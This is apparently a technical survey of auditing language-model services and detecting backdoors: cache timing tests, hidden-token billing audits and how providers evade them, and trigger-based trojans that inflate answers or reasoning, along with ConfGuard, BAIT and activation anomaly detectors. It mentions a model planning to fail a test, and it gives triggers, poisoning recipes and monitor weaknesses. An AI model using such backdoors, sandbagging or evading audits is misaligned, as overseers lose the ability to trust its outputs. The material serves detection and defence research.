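Here $F(t)$ is the share of responses that arrived within $t$ seconds. If 60 percent of the attempted hits arrive within 0.3 seconds but only 30 percent of the misses do, $D$ is at least 0.3. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the provider has no cache. Gu and colleagues required a p-value below $10^{-8}$, with Bonferroni corrections when they ran several versions of a test. With 250 response times per group, the gap must be about 0.27 or more to meet that threshold.

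They found caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and 7 of those shared the cache across all customers. The table gives some of the p-values, all from client times except Replicate's, for which only server times were available.

| Service | Who sent the earlier prompt | Times sent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | A different customer | 1 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | A different customer | 1 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷⁴ |
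| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | A different customer | 1 | 0.41 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | A different customer | 25 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | A colleague in the same organization | 1 | 1.7 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | A different customer | 25 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek Chat | The same user | 25 | 0.75 |

Replicate's p-value is the smallest this test can return with 250 timings per group, because every attempted cache hit was faster than every miss. The two results for Claude 3 Haiku match Anthropic's documentation, which described a cache shared within an organization but not beyond it, so the test gave the right answer where the researchers could check it.

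The OpenAI embedding model shows that a test can miss an effect because the experimenter failed to produce it. The service probably sent each request to one of several servers with separate caches, so after a single earlier request, the next one rarely reached the server that held the cached copy. Recording both client and server times also helped with this model. In a preliminary test with identical prompts from the same user, the client times gave a p-value of $7.6 \times 10^{-9}$, just above the corrected threshold of $5 \times 10^{-9}$, while the server times gave $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$, which is below it.

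DeepSeek's result is a stronger reason not to read much into a negative timing test. Gu and colleagues could confirm that their requests were hitting the service's cache, because the responses included the number of tokens read from it, but the response times showed no significant difference.

Even where the result for the group was overwhelming, single responses were often ambiguous. The average precision for identifying individual attempted hits was mostly around 0.8, where guessing would give 0.5, and it fell toward chance as the prompts got shorter. An auditor can be nearly certain that a service treats two kinds of prompt differently without being able to reliably classify any particular request. A test with 25 earlier requests per measurement used about 34 million prompt tokens, which cost between $1.69 and $8.44 at the chat models' prices. After the researchers disclosed their findings,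 at least five providers made changes, so the table describes 2024 and not the present.

Timing differences were easier to interpret in the caching audit than they would be in a test for hidden behavior. Both groups of prompts were random letters and differed only in whether the server had already processed them, so a difference in time had one likely explanation. A suspected trigger and its control can also differ in meaning. Even a p-value of $10^{-20}$ would show only that the model or the service handles them differently, and the auditor would still have to find out why.

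### NightVision: an error that more runs do not remove

A model's size also affects its response time, which could help an auditor who suspects that a provider has substituted a smaller model. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, present a method called NightVision that estimates a model's depth and total size from outside. It sends long prompts and asks for almost no output, so that reading the prompt takes up most of the time. It then assumes that

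$$T \approx \beta\, L\, \ell^2 d + \alpha,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $\ell$ is the length of the prompt and $d$ is the length of the list of numbers that passes between layers. The prompt length is squared because each token looks back at the earlier ones. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ come from timing other models whose dimensions are public. With those constants and an estimate of $d$, the auditor can solve for $L$.

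NightVision estimates $d$ separately, from the probabilities that the API reports for the tokens it generates. That step is very expensive, requiring more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, while the timing step needs about 10 million. The total number of parameters then follows from the usual proportions of a Llama-style model. With the default proportions, and leaving out a negligible term, the formula simplifies to

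$$P \approx 2Vd + 13\,L\,d^2,$$

where $V$ is the number of different tokens the model can write. For a model with 128,000 tokens, $d = 4{,}096$ and 32 layers, this gives about 1.05 billion plus 6.98 billion, or 8 billion parameters.

For open models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of layer count and parameter count were wrong by about 50 percent on average, even when the researchers supplied the true value of $d$. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the best cases, the error was about 16 percent for layers and 14 percent for parameters. For models below 3 billion parameters, errors often exceeded 100 percent.

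More timing data barely improved the estimates for the larger models. The sample-size formula accounts for random noise, which averages out, but most of NightVision's error seems to come from assuming that one value of $\beta$ fits every model. The Qwen 3.5 models, for instance, fell on a visibly different line from the others. The squared term may not fit every commercial service either. In Epoch AI's measurements of long prompts, the time added by each extra 10,000 tokens stayed nearly constant on the two Claude models, whereas a squared term would make it grow.

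Ellis and colleagues ran the models on a serving system they set up themselves, so the method's accuracy on a commercial service is unknown. With an error of 50 percent, an auditor could still tell a 70-billion-parameter model from a 7-billion one, but not a 12-billion one from an 8-billion one.

### Hidden tokens on the bill

Providers of reasoning models report exact token counts, so the count looks like a better signal than time, but customers can't verify the part of it that covers hidden reasoning. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reproduce the usage record for a math problem they sent to OpenAI's o4-mini. It lists 130 prompt tokens and 2,950 billed output tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning tokens. The customer can count the remaining 326 in the visible answer but must rely on OpenAI's report for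 the other 2,624.

Elapsed time gives a rough check on the reported number of hidden tokens. At 0.02 seconds per token, 2,624 hidden tokens would take about 52 seconds. If the first visible word arrives after 5 seconds, either the server is generating more than 500 tokens a second or the reported count is too high. A long wait doesn't confirm the count, because a provider can delay an answer, though it cannot generate tokens faster than its hardware allows. The check is also imprecise because techniques such as speculative decoding can raise the speed severalfold.

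Another approach is to predict how much reasoning a question should need. Wang and colleagues' method, PALACE, trains a small language model to read a prompt and its final answer and estimate the number of reasoning tokens in between. The training data come from the provider and include complete reasoning texts. During training, the small model earns a reward of

$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y}\right)$$

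for estimating $\hat{y}$ tokens when the true number is $y$. An estimate of 1,500 for a true count of 2,000 earns 0.75, and an estimate of 4,000 or more earns nothing. A separate classifier sorts prompts into general, math, coding and medical questions, and each type has its own version of the estimator.

The researchers tested PALACE on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a related model, where they knew the true token counts. A three-billion-parameter estimator came within 33 percent of the true count on 87 percent of general questions, but on only 59 to 62 percent of math, coding and medical ones. Its average error was 18 percent on the general questions and 31 to 35 percent on the others. Some of these errors canceled out over a whole dataset, so the predicted total was off by 6 to 14 percent.

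These errors are too large for the estimate to be used to judge a single answer. An estimate within 33 percent of the o4-mini count could fall between about 1,760 and 3,490 tokens, so 200 tokens used for a hidden purpose would not stand out. The method is more promising in a controlled experiment. If its bias is about the same for suspect prompts and their controls, the auditor can subtract the predicted count from the reported count for each answer and compare the differences between the two groups. That would remove some of the variation due to difficulty, though it still relies on the provider's count.

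### What cryptographic and statistical audits add

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to verify the token count without revealing the reasoning. The provider divides the hidden text into blocks and computes a numerical fingerprint for each token. It then hashes each fingerprint, turning it into a short code that is practically impossible to forge. It combines the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one code remains. Giving this final code to an outside auditor commits the provider to a particular sequence of fingerprints.

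The auditor can then pick tokens at random and ask for their fingerprints, along with the codes needed to recompute the final code. For the o4-mini answer, the provider would pad the 2,624 fingerprints to 4,096, the next power of two, and each check would need only 12 neighboring codes. A provider that invented a larger number would have no fingerprints for the missing tokens. But it could add meaningless text and commit to that, so CoIn also uses two small classifiers, one to judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and one to judge whether the block is relevant to the final answer.

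CoIn detected up to 94.7 percent of cases on average when fake tokens outnumbered real ones three to one, but only 40.1 percent when the provider forged 10 percent of the tokens. Real reasoning contains dead ends, which can look irrelevant. The classifier that compares blocks with answers misclassified about 12 percent of honest examples, and the one that compares tokens with blocks misclassified about 17 percent. The full audit samples more blocks before it flags a provider, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it can still flag an honest one, which would then have to reveal its reasoning text. The audit also requires the provider to cooperate from the start.

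Statistical audits look for a pattern across many bills. One method is for services that show the reasoning as text, where the token count can still be uncertain because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. The auditor estimates the expected count for each text, adds up the evidence from the differences between reported and expected counts, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. This can expose a provider that overcharges slightly on each request.

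Hoque and colleagues tested PALACE, CoIn and this statistical method against a dishonest provider and found ways to evade all three. Even when the full reasoning was visible, a provider could overstate its total by about half without the statistical method flagging it. They attribute the failures to each audit checking a substitute for the true count and relying on evidence that the provider controls. CoIn, for example, can establish that the provider committed to a text of a certain length, but not that the model wrote that text while answering the question.

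Hoque and colleagues propose that secure hardware count the tokens and sign the result, which would verify the count for visible text. For hidden reasoning, the signed proof would also have to cover the model's computation, or a trusted third party would have to run the request again. They discuss these options but don't build them, and the cost at commercial scale is unknown.

An auditor looking for hidden behavior needs an accurate token count, but it does not show what the tokens were used for. A model that actually generates 500 tokens planning to fail a test would pass all of these audits.

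### When the provider is the cause

A provider can make answers longer without misreporting anything. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed five ways to do this, including a hidden instruction in the prompt and a modified copy of the model. On four open models, each method made the average answer more than ten times its normal length, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points. A customer could easily mistake this for the model's own tendency to ramble.

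The proposed test relies on the fact that a model already writing at great length has little tendency to stop, so a further request for detail adds relatively little. The auditor sends each question twice, as separate requests, one of which also asks for a longer answer. A question scores 0 if the added request lengthens the answer by more than 60 percent, 1 if it lengthens it by less, and 2 if the answer gets no longer. For example, an answer that grows from 400 tokens to 900 scores 0, while one that grows from 4,000 to 4,600 scores 1. The auditor asks 20 questions, adds up the three highest scores, and flags the service if the total is 3 or more. Using only the highest scores helps to catch a provider that lengthens just some of its answers.

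On average, the test detected 85.1 percent of manipulated services and had a false-positive rate below 2 percent. When Chen and colleagues applied it to 15 commercial services, it flagged 7. They describe these seven as behaving consistently with manipulation, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Their definition of manipulation covers any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve quality. A model trained to write long answers could also respond weakly to a request for more detail, which would make it hard to distinguish from a manipulated one using this test.

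The best way to tell whether the provider or the model is causing odd behavior is to run the same model somewhere else. This is possible for open models, which many companies host and an auditor can run privately. If the behavior appears with one host and disappears with the others, that host is responsible. The table lists other clues, most of which are inferred from the mechanisms and not taken from published tests.

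| Observation | More likely source | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| The visible text has fewer tokens than the bill lists for it | Provider | The auditor used the wrong tokenizer, or the bill includes formatting tokens |
| The reported hidden count rises but the elapsed time doesn't | Provider's reporting | Faster hardware or more effective speculative decoding |
| Answers on all subjects become longer on the same day | Provider's prompt or settings | An unannounced update to the model |
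| Answers are longer only when a particular phrase appears | Model | The provider adds instructions or switches models when it sees the phrase |
| The effect also appears when the auditor runs the original weights | Model | The test prompts themselves cause it |

A modified copy of the model can blur the distinction between a backdoor in the model and interference by the provider. In one of Chen and colleagues' methods, the provider trains the model to write at length whenever a certain string appears, then secretly adds that string to customers' requests. The provider both installs and triggers this backdoor. An outside user would see long answers to ordinary prompts, with no trigger in the text they sent. If the model is closed and has only one host, an auditor would need the provider's logs of the complete prompts, including anything the provider added.

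## Testing for backdoors from response length and token confidence

Response length is most useful for detecting backdoors designed to waste tokens. Most backdoors change what an answer says, and auditors can test for some of these by checking the model's confidence in each token.

### Backdoors that lengthen answers

In October 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues at Penn State University built backdoors that waste computation by making a model's responses longer (*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*). They fine-tuned four open models to summarize documents: Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma3 models with 1 and 12 billion. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples.) The training examples paired the instruction "Tersely summarize the above text" with a short summary, and a request for a verbose summary with a long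 one. To plant the backdoor, the researchers took 2 percent of the terse examples, put "seriously" or "Tell me seriously" before the instruction, and replaced the short summary with the long one.

They measured the effect of an instruction $I'$ with an *inflation rate*:

$$\text{IR}(I') = 100\% \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,|M(x \oplus I')|\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,|M(x \oplus I_{\text{terse}})|\,\big]}$$

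Here $M(x \oplus I)$ is the model's answer to document $x$ followed by instruction $I$, the bars denote length in tokens, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over 200 documents that the model did not see in training. A rate of 100 percent means the new wording has no effect. Both counts come from the same model, so a generally wordy model does not score higher.

With the trigger phrase, summaries of legal cases became 6.2 to 7.3 times longer and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times longer. In models fine-tuned on unaltered data, the same phrase changed the length by less than 7 percent. The difference between the datasets roughly follows the training data, where the long summaries were about five times the length of the short ones for legal cases and about three times for news articles.

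Reading the summaries would not have exposed the backdoor, because another language model rated the triggered ones at least as relevant and accurate as the terse ones. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote summaries 95 to 112 percent as long as a clean model's, so the backdoor was also hard to notice in ordinary use.

An outside user who suspected the right trigger phrase could detect the effect by timing responses. The short and long legal summaries in the training data averaged 30 and 157 tokens. At 0.02 seconds per token, the difference is about 2.5 seconds, which a handful of runs would reveal even if response times had a standard deviation of one second.

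The comparison with a clean model is important, as a version of the attack with "Briefly" instead of "Tersely" as the trigger shows. The poisoned models also wrote long summaries when asked to summarize "succinctly" or "compactly", so an honest user could easily set off the backdoor by accident. But these synonyms also made the clean models' summaries considerably longer, though by less. Fine-tuning had probably taught the models to write a single sentence only in response to the exact word "Tersely". With any other word for "briefly", a clean model partly reverts to a more usual short summary, and three sentences are a large increase over a baseline of one. An auditor with only the suspect model could mistake this increase for a backdoor.

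### Searching for a phrase that lengthens answers

Li and colleagues also built a detector that doesn't need to know the trigger but assumes that the backdoor changes response length. It tries every English token in the model's vocabulary (about 41,000 for Qwen3) as a possible trigger and records how much longer the answers become. It keeps the ten best and extends each by one token at a time, stopping when another token improves the score by less than 10 percent. The detector flags the model if the best phrase adds more than a set number of tokens to the answers.

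A search based on response length alone mostly finds ordinary words that ask for a longer answer. For one poisoned model, "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed" ranked near the top, while the real trigger word, "seriously", ranked 150th. Words like these made the clean models' legal summaries 5.5 to 8.3 times longer, about as much as the backdoor did, so the length-only search flagged 66 of 80 clean models.

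To correct for this, the researchers subtract a penalty from each phrase's score. The penalty is large if the phrase shifts the model's activations in the same direction as a request for a verbose summary does. A word that openly asks for detail therefore loses most of its advantage, while a trigger with an unrelated meaning keeps more of its score. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to 7th place and false alarms fell to 13 of 80 clean models, while the detector still caught at least 80% of poisoned models in each setting.

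A false-positive rate of 16 percent is still high if a positive result is treated as an accusation. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a lot of computing. By the researchers' formula for computing time, a full audit that recovers a three-token trigger would take about 30 to 87 hours on a single A100 GPU, depending on the model.

### Backdoors that lengthen reasoning

An attacker can also make a model waste tokens in its chain of thought. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a stilted but innocent-looking instruction as the trigger: "Painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations." They poisoned 10 to 40 percent of the fine-tuning examples by putting a long, fluent passage with no logical content before the real reasoning. Across six models, the trigger made reasoning 7 to 18 times longer on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 30 to 64 times longer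 on the easier problems of GSM8K.

The attack is supposed to leave the final answers correct. This roughly held for the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where accuracy changed by at most 8 percent in the main experiments, but accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 86 percent for some smaller models. Token counts were a much better sign of triggered reasoning than writing style. A classifier that used features such as sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation distinguished triggered from normal reasoning with only 67 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. In nearly every triggered run, the reasoning was more than twice the normal median length.

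Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) made the effect adjustable in *BadReasoner*. Their trigger is the word "TODO" at the end of the prompt, and each repetition adds another round of double-checking. The table gives average token counts on GSM8K, with clean fine-tuned models for comparison.

| Model | No trigger | "TODO" once | "TODO" twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, clean | 150 | 129 | 130 |
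| DeepSeek-R1-7B, backdoored | 135 | 315 | 458 |
| QwQ-32B, clean | 142 | 142 | 145 |
| QwQ-32B, backdoored | 162 | 313 | 424 |

A graded response like this is stronger evidence than a single long answer, because few benign causes would make a model reason longer with each repetition of a meaningless word. The extra reasoning sometimes improved accuracy. On MATH-500, the triggered models scored 20 to 36 percentage points higher than clean models given the same prompts, perhaps because the fine-tuning data had taught all the models to reason too briefly. An auditor looking for a drop in accuracy would have missed this backdoor.

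Some backdoors shorten reasoning instead of lengthening it. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) describes attacks that train a model to skip its chain of thought when the trigger appears, which makes its answers faster but often less reliable. A test for reasoning backdoors should therefore look for both longer and shorter reasoning.

Very long reasoning also doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. In the OverThink attack, which Gu and colleagues include in their survey of latency attacks, the attacker hides decoy puzzles in public web pages. A model that reads such a page while answering a question may also work through the puzzles, using up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens even though its weights are unchanged. An auditor can check for this by repeating the request without the retrieved pages.

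### Unusually confident text

A backdoor that makes a model output a particular sentence may produce responses of normal length, but the model's confidence can still be abnormal. In ordinary writing, the probability of the most likely next token is often high, but it drops wherever the text could reasonably continue in several ways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ConfGuard* that these drops are almost absent when a backdoored model outputs its planted sentence.

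They attribute this to repetition in training. If an attacker poisons 10 percent of 10,000 examples with the same target sentence and trains the model for three passes, the model processes that sentence 3,000 times and each ordinary example only three times, so it memorizes the sentence.

ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens whose top probability is above 0.99 and resets the count to zero at any other token. If the count exceeds 10, it flags the answer as the output of a backdoor and stops the model. The check needs only the top probability for each token, which some commercial services provide, and it adds almost no delay (5.44 seconds per answer instead of 5.42).

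The researchers tested the rule on three models, using rare words, a sentence structure and three writing styles as triggers. This table gives the averages over the five triggers when the planted text was a command to download and run a malicious script. Each cell shows the true-positive rate followed by the false-positive rate, in percent.

| Model | SIQA (everyday reasoning) | UltraChat (conversation) | CommonsenseQA |
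|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8 / 9.4 | 99.7 / 3.8 | 97.7 / 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 / 1.7 | 99.3 / 5.3 | 97.0 / 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7 / 1.4 | 98.8 / 6.0 | 94.1 / 18.6 |

ConfGuard did worse in some tests than its averages suggest. When the trigger was a rare word and the planted text was a web link, it wrongly flagged 60 percent of Qwen's clean answers on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already been trained on this dataset or something similar, which would make it very confident on ordinary questions. Any memorized text, such as a software license, a famous speech or the standard opening lines of a program, could cause the same false alarm.

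The experimental conditions also favored the method. The planted text was always a fixed sentence, and the 10 percent poisoning rate was five times the rate in the Penn State study. On CommonsenseQA, the detection rate approached 100 percent only when the poisoning rate reached about 15 percent. ConfGuard would probably miss the summary backdoors, because their output differs for every document and contains no fixed sentence.

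Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DualSentinel*, criticize ConfGuard for ignoring how confident clean models can be on factual questions. Their detector measures the spread of the probabilities at each step as an entropy,

$$e = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i ,$$

where the $q_i$ are the probabilities of the most likely tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. While a model produced planted text, the entropy mostly stayed below 0.01. With only two candidate tokens, that would require giving one of them a probability of about 0.999.

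When DualSentinel finds a stretch of low, steady entropy, it reruns the request with an added instruction to do a different task. A clean model that was confidently stating a fact will switch to the new task, while a triggered model should keep producing the planted text. Pang and colleagues report near-perfect detection with almost no false positives. But a malicious instruction in the prompt produces the same pattern, so a positive result does not establish that the weights contain a backdoor.

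The signal is much weaker in agents. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) compared token probabilities in multi-step tasks with and without the trigger. With the trigger, the attacker's target tokens were slightly more probable on average, but not consistently, even when the backdoor controlled the agent's behavior. High confidence is not a general sign of dishonesty either. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found that instructions to state falsehoods made some models more confident in their tokens and others less.

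### Small changes and missing triggers

Suppose a trigger makes a coding model turn off a security check on network connections by writing `verify=False` instead of `verify=True`. The answer has about the same number of tokens and takes the same time. ConfGuard would not flag the altered word, because its rule requires at least 11 confident tokens in a row.

If the backdoor instead adds a 12-token line of code, the answer takes 0.24 seconds longer. If response times have a standard deviation of 1 second, an auditor would need about 270 runs per group to detect the difference, and would already have to know the trigger. Programs for the same task also vary in length by far more than one line.

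Backdoors this small may be easier to find in the weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), the backdoor replaced the web host in an answer with another. A language model that wasn't given the trigger reviewed a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed the weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. This check requires the weights from before and after the update.

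A test that examines outputs for abnormal length or confidence cannot work unless the backdoor activates during the test. If a fraction $q$ of possible test prompts would activate it, the chance that at least one of $k$ independently chosen prompts does so is

$$1 - (1-q)^k .$$

If one prompt in a million activates a backdoor, 10,000 test prompts have only a 1 percent chance of including one that does. Unless the backdoor sometimes fires at random, repeating a single prompt is even less likely to trigger it, because the auditor tests only one wording.

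Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, measured how often ordinary use triggers a backdoor by accident. They fine-tuned six open models to produce labels such as "data exfiltration" in response to malicious requests, then sent each model 20 everyday prompts, ten times each. Only 1 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model ever activated a backdoor. The prompt was "I lost my credentials can you help", which is close to the requests used as triggers.

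They then fed each answer back to the model as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. These loops activated a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations and in five of the six models. In one loop, a conversation that began with "What is Python?" turned into repeated offers of help. At step 8 the model wrote a request for database credentials, which activated the backdoor when it became the prompt at step 9. The loops also produced two false positives on an original model, where a harmless mention of surveillance matched one of the suspicious keywords. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false positives and still detected backdoors in the same five models.

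These rates would probably be much lower in a realistic attack. Backdoor examples made up 80 percent of the fine-tuning data, while Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1 to 3 percent. A model that has to invent the user's next message will tend to imitate the messages it saw in training, and here most of those were triggers. The clean comparison models also had no fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how often the loops would flag a model with harmless fine-tuning.

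Letting a model write freely is no more reliable. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose backdoor responds to users obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

A scanner called BAIT searches for the planted sentence, so it doesn't need the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that a backdoored model tends to give the rest of that sentence a high probability when an auditor adds its first token after ordinary prompts. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and looks for one that leads to the same confident continuation across many prompts. According to Hasan and Hossain, it reached an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models. Like ConfGuard, it depends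 on a fixed target sentence.

Auditors can also benefit from imprecise triggers, because they may activate a backdoor without knowing its exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could activate several kinds of backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), the planted behavior appeared in 94 to 95 percent of cases with the most precise triggers and in 0 to 18 percent without them. With weaker triggers, the behavior often appeared even when the trigger was absent. But according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an attacker can train a model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, which would remove this advantage.

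## Testing for backdoors from the statistics of internal activations

A backdoor that changes one word of an answer barely affects the answer's length or timing, but the model still has to detect the trigger and respond to it, and it does both through its activations. Someone who has the weights can therefore record the activations and look for inputs that produce unusual ones.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

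*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduces the problem with the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The goal is to distinguish the two cases even though the predicted pictures look the same. For a backdoor, the equivalent question is whether the model reached its answer in the normal way.

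Answering that question fully would require an explanation of how the model normally works, which nobody has for a large model. Researchers mostly use a simpler statistical test:

1. Run the model on trusted inputs and record its activations.
2. Model the distribution of those activations, for instance by their averages and how they vary together.
3. Run the model on a new input and measure how far its activations are from that distribution.
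4. Flag the input if the distance exceeds a threshold.

This test needs no examples of the trigger or the bad behavior. A linear probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier that must be trained on labeled activations, such as those from honest and deceptive answers.

Like the tests that examine answers, anomaly detection can flag a trigger only if it appears in the input. The method is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, because an attacker has to send the trigger to exploit the backdoor.

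### The Mahalanobis distance

The standard measure of how unusual a set of activations is, given the trusted ones, is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for the new input, and $\mu$ is the average of that list over the trusted inputs. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to departures from $\mu$ in directions where the trusted inputs vary little.

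Suppose a layer has only two activations, both with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On trusted inputs they nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. The formula then simplifies to

$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho\, x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

An input with activations (1.5, 1.5) has $D^2 = 0.45/0.19 \approx 2.4$ and a distance of about 1.5. An input with activations (1.5, −1.5) has $D^2 = 8.55/0.19 = 45$ and a distance of about 6.7. Each value is unremarkable on its own, since about 13 percent of values on a bell curve are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average. A test that checked the activations separately would treat the two inputs alike. If the activations follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 31 percent of trusted inputs are at least as far out as the first input, but fewer than one in a billion are as far out as the second.

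A real layer is much harder to describe, because the covariance matrix for 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. If there are fewer trusted inputs than activations, the matrix has no inverse, so researchers often blend it with a simpler, invertible matrix.

### Choosing the layer, the trusted inputs and the threshold

There is no rule for choosing the best layer in advance. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, used one layer in the middle or later part of each model, reasoning that features relevant to safety have formed by then but the activations are not yet mainly about choosing the next word. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, computed Mahalanobis distances at eight layers spread through a 26-layer model and combined them. An auditor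 who tries every layer and reports the one that worked best has used the correct answers to choose the layer, so the test will probably be less accurate on a new model.

For each input in the trusted set, the auditor should trust both the model's answer and how the model reached it. In practice, auditors usually have to assume that ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. Keenan and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is wrong, using their own detection method on an image classifier. When 5 percent of the trusted images contained the trigger, the method's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference.

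An auditor can set the threshold by scoring trusted inputs that weren't used to fit the distribution and choosing the value that only 5 percent of them exceed. This fixes the false-positive rate on familiar inputs but doesn't determine how many bad inputs the test will catch. Chen and colleagues measured how well several methods distinguished ordinary text from harmful requests, hate speech and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91, but at a 5 percent false-positive rate it caught only 41 to 64 percent of the unsafe cases. A linear probe trained on labeled unsafe examples caught 90 to 96 percent.

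Even a 5 percent false-positive rate is high for a monitor, because a service with a million harmless requests a day would get 50,000 false alarms daily.

### Quirky models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether anomaly detection can reveal which of two methods a model is using to answer a question. They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that came with a person's name. The models were meant to answer correctly if the name was Alice or one of a group of similar names, and to follow a faulty rule if it was Bob or one of another group.

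The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with new names from both groups. A good detector therefore had to ignore the harmless changes in difficulty and name and respond only to the faulty reasoning.

Besides the Mahalanobis distance, the researchers tried the *local outlier factor*, which measures how isolated an input is compared with its nearest trusted neighbors. Other detectors estimated how much each attention head contributed to the answer, or checked whether rephrasing the question changed the answer. The local outlier factor on activations had an average AUROC of 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance. Rephrasing, which they tried only on Mistral, did no better than guessing.

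The task mattered much more than the detector. The table gives AUROC averaged over detectors. An asterisk marks cases where the model failed to learn to answer differently for the two groups of names.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Modular addition | 0.878* | 0.890 |
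| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524* |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529* |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415* |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Llama had no hidden behavior to detect in the three cases marked with asterisks, so those low scores are not failures of detection. The population and science tasks had a different flaw, which was that the correct answer was nearly always "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, so even ordinary test questions could look anomalous. Sentiment is the clearest failure of detection, because the models learned the faulty rule and the detectors still performed at about chance.

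Some of the high scores are also doubtful. Mistral did not learn the quirk in modular addition, yet the detectors could tell the two groups of names apart with an AUROC of 0.878, probably by responding to the names themselves. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the experiment that used only the names Alice and Bob. The detectors also did about as well on questions where the correct rule and the faulty rule give the same answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to achieve this, but a detector that responded only to names would do it too.

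EleutherAI, which ran the study, found that performance depended largely on how far apart the average activations were for the two groups of names. These averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. When they are close, switching to another activation-based detector is unlikely to help much. The results of the Mahalanobis detector and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so the two methods mostly succeeded and failed together.

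### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues developed a method that tests changes to the model's weights instead of examining its activations. It makes many small random changes and records how each one affects the model's *loss* on an input, a measure of how improbable the model's original answer has become. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, the changes should affect their losses in a similar way.

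For example, suppose four changes raise the loss on a trusted prompt by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. If they raise the loss on a new prompt by 2, 4, 6 and 8, the two sets of numbers have a correlation of 1. If they raise it by 3, 1, 4 and 2, the correlation is 0, which suggests that the model handles the new prompt differently. The score is the average correlation with all $n$ trusted inputs $z_i$,

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}(\ell_x, \ell_{z_i}),$$

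where $\ell_x$ is the sequence of losses on input $x$. A low score indicates an anomaly.

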